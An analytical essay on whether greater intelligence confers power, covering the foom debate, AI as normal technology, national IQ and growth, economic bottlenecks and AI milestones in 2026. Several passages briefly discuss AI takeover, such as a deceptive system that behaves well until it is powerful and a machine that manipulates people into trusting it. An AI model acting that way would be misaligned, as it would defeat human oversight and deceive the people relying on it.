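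This definition offers a way out of Patel's dilemma. Stalin's party, police and army were all part of his environment, so his intelligence was whatever ability he would have kept without them. The claim that intelligence brings control could then turn out to be false. Patel would say it mostly is false among humans, because people lose most of their power when they lose their position. The definition can't show that a machine would be different.

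MIRI's argument for that relied mainly on speed. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, since a machine that is ten times slower can do all the same things if its owner is willing to wait ten times as long. MIRI replied that saving time is what makes a fast mind dangerous. Like Vinge, it imagined minds a million times faster than ours, and it calculated that a group of scientists thinking at that speed could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. MIRI compared this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and thought such a person could conceivably come to dominate that age.

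MIRI is right that speed matters in a conflict, since a plan is useless to an opponent who thinks of it after losing. Its time traveller argument is weaker, because much of the traveller's advantage comes from equipment that modern people made. Without that equipment, a physicist in the eleventh century would first have to persuade somebody to provide food and shelter. MIRI conceded that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, resources might matter more than thinking speed, and people could more easily monitor and regulate the machine.

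Davis and MIRI also disagreed about how a machine might win people over. Davis pointed out that a master manipulator would need to understand well what people consider moral, and saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine that understood morality to follow it. MIRI answered that a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. If so, a machine could gain trust it didn't deserve, and its need for human cooperation would not make it safe.

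### What people let machines do

Davis thought conventional programs, whose behaviour people understand well, should control power grids and nuclear weapons. He treated power as something people can refuse to give a machine. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built a view of AI around that idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

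Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people usually call intelligence into capability and power, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like the anthropologists who study cumulative culture, they trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to the unaided brain. They regard AI as another tool that adds to human power, so they compare AI with people who use AI.

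Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as the belief that growing capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to humans losing control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they would keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can do this, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals instead.

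Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations already do much of this. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Companies can also audit AI systems, monitor what they do, and give each one access only to what its task requires. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to act differently. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an important engineering problem, but they expect other AI systems to help detect such deception, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about power.

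Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more here because, if power depends on cooperation, a machine that could talk anyone into anything would have all the cooperation it needed. They found existing tests of persuasion unconvincing because participants had so little to lose. In one test, participants were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity.

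The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo leads, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Alexander co-wrote. The group saw no reason to suppose that the limit of persuasion lies at the human level. The most charismatic person in a city of a million will usually be more charismatic than the most charismatic person in a village of 100, and someone who had seen only the village couldn't have predicted Ronald Reagan. They compared putting the limit at the best human seen so far to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they thought that intelligence is clear enough to compare when the gap is large, as it is between Mozart and a tree shrew.

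Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reply mostly missed their point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they explained that they had never thought human ability was fixed, since forecasters improve with better polls and software, including AI. They meant that fast calculation helps much less in forecasting than in chess. The clarification is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because if experts used an AI system that made excellent forecasts, their team would match it by definition.

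The AI Futures Project's better objection was that people hand over influence carelessly. Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn many of their examples of slow adoption from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. The project answered that the least cautious people will set the pace. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures matter to the view that power rests on cooperation. A doctor who consults a chatbot still signs the prescription, so the chatbot does not yet have authority. But an adviser whom everyone consults can have a lot of influence without holding any office, and it isn't clear who would withdraw that influence if the advice became untrustworthy.

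In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures team published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five agreed that nobody should let current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if, within a decade, people built and deployed systems that could learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans. They expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, which has already proved too cautious, because AI models were producing major new mathematical proofs by 2026. Those proofs show great capability, but they did not give the models authority over anyone.

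In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that his framework still holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. On LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology* accepts his points about unreliable systems and slow adoption but argues that he and Kapoor still understate how much AI will change human life. The disagreement is partly about what people will choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, which makes their view a recommendation as well as a forecast. Such limits last only as long as people enforce them, and competition gives companies and governments a reason to stop enforcing them.

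### Clever nations

Patel also used Garett Jones's work to argue that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel thinks that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire.

Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider estimated that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages among individuals, while one extra point in a country's average goes with roughly 6% more output per person. If both figures hold over a 15-point gap, the higher-scoring person earns about 16% more, but the higher-scoring country produces about 140% more per person.

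Jones attributes the gap to spillovers, the benefits that people get from one another's skills. One kind comes from teamwork. If a product needs ten steps and each worker gets their step right 90% of the time, only 35% of the products will work. If they each get it right 95% of the time, 60% will work. A careful worker is therefore much more valuable among other careful workers.

Experiments support Jones's claim that high-scoring groups cooperate more. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had them repeatedly play a two-player game. Each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The groups cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose until it was almost universal in the high-scoring groups, and fell in the low-scoring ones. This helps answer Alexander's story of the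 fish farmers, since more intelligent farmers might learn to keep their filters. But two players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, which is much harder among a thousand farms.

The evidence from countries is worse. The best-known estimates of national IQ come from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002). They had test results for only 81 of the 185 countries they covered, and guessed the rest from the results of neighbouring countries. Rebecca Sear, who studies human evolution and populations, reviewed later versions of the data in 2022 and concluded that nobody should use them. Many samples were tiny or unrepresentative. The figure for Angola came from 19 people, and Eritrea's came from children in orphanages.

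Alexander defended the estimates in a January 2025 post, "How To Stop Worrying And Learn To Love Lynn's National IQ Estimates". Critics had found it absurd that some African countries could have average IQs of 60 or 70. Alexander replied that anyone who believes illness, hunger and bad schools lower test scores should expect very low scores where these are common. He added that people with an IQ of 60 in rich countries often have a genetic disorder or brain injury that causes other difficulties too, so they are a poor guide to how a healthy farmer with the same score would manage.

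These are good reasons not to reject a low average just because it sounds impossible, but a sample of 19 people is still too small to represent Angola. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed African test results more systematically and found an average of about 80, while Lynn had put it below 70. They also found that the puzzles in the most widely used test were a relatively weak measure of general intelligence among Africans. Alexander's defence also creates a problem for Jones, because if poverty causes low scores, some of the correlation between scores and national wealth comes from wealth raising scores.

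Better health and schooling can raise test scores a great deal. In one rural district of Kenya, children's scores on a reasoning test rose by about 26 points between 1984 and 1998. When American companies began adding iodine to salt in the 1920s, IQ rose by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population, according to James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil. Jones accepts that such improvements are possible and wants governments to pursue them. Higher scores could also be both a result and a cause of wealth. But if each point caused 6% more output, a lasting 26-point rise across a whole country would make it more than four times as rich, and nobody has shown that higher scores alone have an effect close to that size.

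Jones's argument doesn't depend on Lynn's numbers. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used international school tests in mathematics and science, which have much better samples, to compare the growth of 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher tended to grow about two percentage points faster each year. Over 40 years, that would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. Scores predicted growth far better than years of schooling did. This is the best evidence for the group claim, although the tests measure skills taught in school at least as much as they measure g.

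The main rival explanation is institutions, meaning laws, courts and political arrangements. To test it, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, used the death rates of early European colonists. They argued that these rates had shaped countries' institutions but could not otherwise affect their wealth today. Europeans stayed where few settlers died, and set up courts and property rights for themselves. In colonies where many died, rulers mostly set up systems for extracting wealth. These places are much poorer today, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to the institutions they inherited.

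David Albouy found that this study used death rates borrowed from other countries for 36 of its 64 countries. Edward Glaeser and colleagues pointed out that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so their skills could explain the same pattern. Neither the study nor Jones's comparisons of test scores can therefore rule out the other's explanation.

Korea is a cleaner case. In 1945 the victorious powers divided a people who shared a language and a history, and South Korea is now more than twenty times as rich per person as North Korea. Nobody thinks a difference in ability between the two populations in 1945 caused that. China remained poor under Mao, then grew very fast with largely the same population once its government allowed markets. Jones can reply that China's skills help to explain why it grew so much faster than other countries that adopted markets. That may be right,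 but those skills did little for the Chinese until the government changed its policies.

Emigration shows how much a person's earnings depend on other people. A worker who moves from Haiti to the United States can earn several times as much almost at once, with the same brain and education. Jones would credit the skills of the worker's new colleagues, while Acemoglu would credit the laws and courts. The pay rise alone can't show which of them is right.

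## What limits what more intelligence can achieve?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one machine could get far ahead of everyone else, because he expects AI, like people, to depend on the work of others. A migrant from Haiti, for example, earns more in the United States partly because of what other people there have already built. Hanson argued about this with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They used "foom" to mean an intelligence explosion in which a single project's AI improves so fast, perhaps within weeks, that it overtakes the rest of the world. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

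### Thousands of small improvements

Hanson began by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool. Its tools help improve one another, and it plans to keep nearly every improvement to itself until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and the kind of linked text used on the web. But these tools didn't make the team much better at inventing tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. In their published debate,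 Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly each improvement feeds into the next. He argued that an AI might rewrite the program it thinks with, whereas inventing a mouse doesn't improve the inventor's brain.

Hanson also objected to the idea that intelligence is a single thing that someone could improve. In "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 post reprinted in *Our Future*, he imagines someone who discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer and better at improving the theory, and soon conquers the world. The story sounds silly because "better" sums up many separate qualities, and Hanson thinks "intelligence" does too.

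He went further in "I Still Don't Get Foom", his 2014 response on Overcoming Bias to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He argues that a system good at all of them would probably need thousands of good parts, and that a small project couldn't improve so many at once. He compares the idea of a lone superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry would involve iron and coal, and picturing a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it about in the town square.

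Alexander's evidence that one factor accounts for most of the variance in AI benchmark scores doesn't refute this. Hanson points out that if most tasks use many of the same parts, scores on different tests will rise together even if the parts vary independently. But AI companies have since found something close to a general way to improve performance, since training a language model with more data and computing power makes it better at thousands of tasks together. This training is extremely expensive, though, and every rich competitor can do it too.

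*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from Yudkowsky's side, quotes Hanson's forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may one day double every few months. Hanson disputes only that one small project could grow that fast while everyone else stands still. He asks why, if better software makes it easier to write better software, that wouldn't help the rest of the world nearly as much.

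### When gains produce more gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The important number is k, the average number of splits that each split causes. For an AI, k can stand for the size of each gain relative to the one before. Suppose a machine starts with an ability of 100, and its first improvement adds 10. If k stays at 0.5, the next gains are 5, 2.5 and so on, and the machine's ability never reaches 120. Its ability would grow without limit if k stayed at 1 or more.

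| Number of improvements | Ability if k = 0.8 | Ability if k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 10 | 145 | 360 |
| 20 | 149 | 1,967 |
| 50 | 150 | about 455,000 |

Both processes begin with the same improvement, but the first stops at 150 and the second continues indefinitely. Yudkowsky also describes a much worse case, in which the gain grows only with the logarithm of the work. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work bring a gain of 6. Adding those 6 units to the next round raises the gain only to 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing.

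The speed of each round also matters. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a few neutrons came out late. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories resembles the reactor with the delay, and one that can improve its own code resembles the reactor without it. Yudkowsky notes that an investment that returns 0.1% an hour is far better than one that returns 100-fold annually if the investor can keep reinvesting, because the hourly returns compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year.

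Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1, partly because evolution kept improving human brains without obvious difficulty. He argues that human history can't show what reinvestment would do, because farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to build a larger brain or faster neurons. That is a good reason not to assume that AI will progress at the pace of past economies, but it doesn't establish a value for k. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody understands minds as well as the physicists in Chicago understood uranium.

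In response to Hanson's main point, Yudkowsky conceded that knowledge usually spreads. China was growing faster than Australia because it could import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Chimpanzees, by contrast, couldn't import human genes and fell further behind. AI projects that fell behind would also be unable to catch up if projects kept secrets and built systems so different that an improvement to one was useless to the others. A project only seven days ahead might then gain an unbeatable lead. Yudkowsky thought this outcome likelier, mainly because he expected the returns to be so large.

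### Who predicted better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post written about fifteen years after the debate began, checks the predictions that had been tested by then. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to enter millions of facts into a computer by hand, and Yudkowsky had rightly dismissed it. But Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter far more than computing power. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. The breakthroughs that followed needed enormous computing power. Companies also converged on one basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it could help all of them, as Hanson's economic arguments suggested.

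The post puts Hanson slightly ahead, and some readers disagreed. One thought it nearly impossible for two language models to exchange knowledge directly, and another added that companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Yudkowsky also got credit in the comments for expecting very general AI fairly soon, and Hanson for expecting huge investments by companies that sell to the world. Dividing the credit between them seems fairest. In 2017, according to *Our Future*, Hanson still put advanced AI several centuries away unless somebody first copied a human brain into a computer. He was wrong about how soon machines would become capable, but so far he has been right that no single project would leave the others far behind.

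### Harder problems and better surroundings

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that each gain in intelligence will probably be harder to find than the last. He cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvements in what computers can do.

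The first finding is a serious problem for anyone who simply assumes that k stays above 1. But the number of researchers grew eighteenfold over about four decades, which is only 7% a year. If a company could double its number of AI researchers every year, it could find ideas faster even if they kept getting harder to find at the old rate.

The second finding depends on the scale used. In chess, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly similar number of Elo points, so progress looks linear. But each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. The claim that intelligence grows slowly therefore means little without units, and the same is true of Yudkowsky's line from the village idiot to Einstein.

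In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to the idea of a mind that improves by itself, arguing that intelligence works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He also argued that most human problem-solving ability is stored outside the brain, in language, books and tools, and that no individual has ever designed a better mind alone. He added that science already uses its own results to improve itself, yet has progressed at a fairly steady pace even as the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

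Yudkowsky replied that brains shaped by life on the savanna had taken people to the Moon, so a mind can do very well outside the setting that formed it. Chollet can answer that those people relied on knowledge their culture had accumulated. But his argument, like the anthropologists' case for cumulative culture, is weaker when applied to a machine that has learned from most of what people have written and whose owners can give it tools and laboratories.

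### The slowest step

Even an AI that kept improving would need more than intelligence to get results. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, with four spent finding and designing it, six testing it in patients, and two getting it approved and building a factory. If an AI does the first stage a hundred times faster, the whole process still takes just over eight years, which is about one and a half times as fast as before. Completing the first stage instantly would save only another two weeks.

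Economists call inputs complements when more of one can't easily replace another. A factory with 100 bicycle frames and 10,000 pairs of wheels can make only 100 bicycles. Most work is less rigid, so economists use models in which extra of one input still helps a little. In one common version, machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Output rises by 11% if s is 10%, doubles if s is 50%, and rises tenfold if s is 90%. Bottlenecks therefore limit output most while people still do much of the work, and much less once machines can do nearly all of it.

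Intelligence can also widen a bottleneck. If the AI chose such promising drugs that patients had to take part in only three years of trials instead of six, the twelve years would shrink to about five. How much that happens is the central question in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He proposed asking how much a little more intelligence helps with each kind of task, as an economist asks what another worker adds to a farm. He listed five things that limit it:

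- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, however fast the scientist thinks.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists can't choose between theories if no accelerator can test them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and refusal to cooperate.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, can't be broken.

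Amodei expected these limits, except for physical laws, to be strict at first and then loosen as AI found quicker experiments and ways around obstacles. He guessed that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, and for much of that time they lacked an idea rather than an experiment.

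That example shows that better thinking can sometimes save decades, but not how often. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is an informed guess, and his company sells the AI that would produce it. Even though he imagines a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, he predicts far slower change than the takeover in weeks that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated.

Recent economic models disagree about how much AI will increase growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in "Past Automation and Future A.I." (2026), estimated how automation had affected American growth and used the results to simulate the future. AI accelerates growth in their model, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and about 19% higher in 2060, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. The forecast assumes that machines take over tasks at roughly the historical pace, so it would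 be far too low if AI does so much faster. Pascual Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed" (2025) considers what happens once computers can do all the work that is essential for growth. In his model, human labor then stops limiting growth, and the economy grows as fast as computing power does.

Computing power could be the bottleneck in AI research too, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) examined four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see whether more research labour could replace computing power. Two analyses of the same data supported opposite answers to Hanson and Yudkowsky's question. In one, labour was a good substitute for computing power, which would allow an AI to improve itself quickly on the machines it already had. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, the two were almost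 perfect complements, so extra labour would soon achieve little without more computing power.

### The record of 2026

In 2007 Yudkowsky named three feats together: a trip to Mars, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for ageing. AI has now helped to achieve the second. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

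Levent Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

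Hardly anyone had expected a solution so soon. In August, an earlier research version of Claude was asked to settle the hypothesis and managed only a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the problem no closer to a solution. It was solved three months later. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The slow progress of human mathematicians had been a poor guide to what more intelligence could do.

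Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, because people had said in advance that this result would be a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, a model could prove the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

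Mathematics is the field where Amodei's limits matter least. A mathematician needs no cells, patients or permits, and Lean can check each step of an AI's proof without waiting for anyone. But human understanding has been slower, even here. Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof, and other mathematicians are trying to turn it into something people can follow. The institute that offers a $1 million prize for the problem requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president told reporters that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

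The story also offers some support for Hanson's view. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument about a similar problem in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, OpenAI had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that proof combined many ideas people had already toyed with. His first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without any AI. If that draft is correct, a human reached the same result at nearly the same time.

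The race between companies also looks more like what Hanson expected than what Yudkowsky did. In 2022 Hanson observed in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Update* that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still overtaking each other within weeks. Hanson also wrote in 2022 that AI systems did "basically zero" self-improvement, which was a fair description at the time, but by late 2026 whether AI was already speeding up AI research had become a serious question. Yudkowsky can reply that a race stays close until one competitor's gains start to compound, so a close race today is weak evidence about what comes next.

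Paid work gives a broader test than mathematics. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

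That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is good only at puzzles. But the model still failed at more than half of the projects in the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The index also leaves out jobs that depend on talking to clients or working in a team, where human bottlenecks should matter most. It therefore shows that AI can now do much more of the work that needs only a computer, but provides little evidence about work that has to wait for other people.

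Curing ageing would be a harder test of what intelligence can do. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug tomorrow, researchers would need fifty years to show directly that sixty-year-olds who took it usually lived to 110. A sufficiently clever AI might cut the wait to a few years by finding an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts a long life. But it would need good enough data about ageing people to convince regulators that the sign was reliable.
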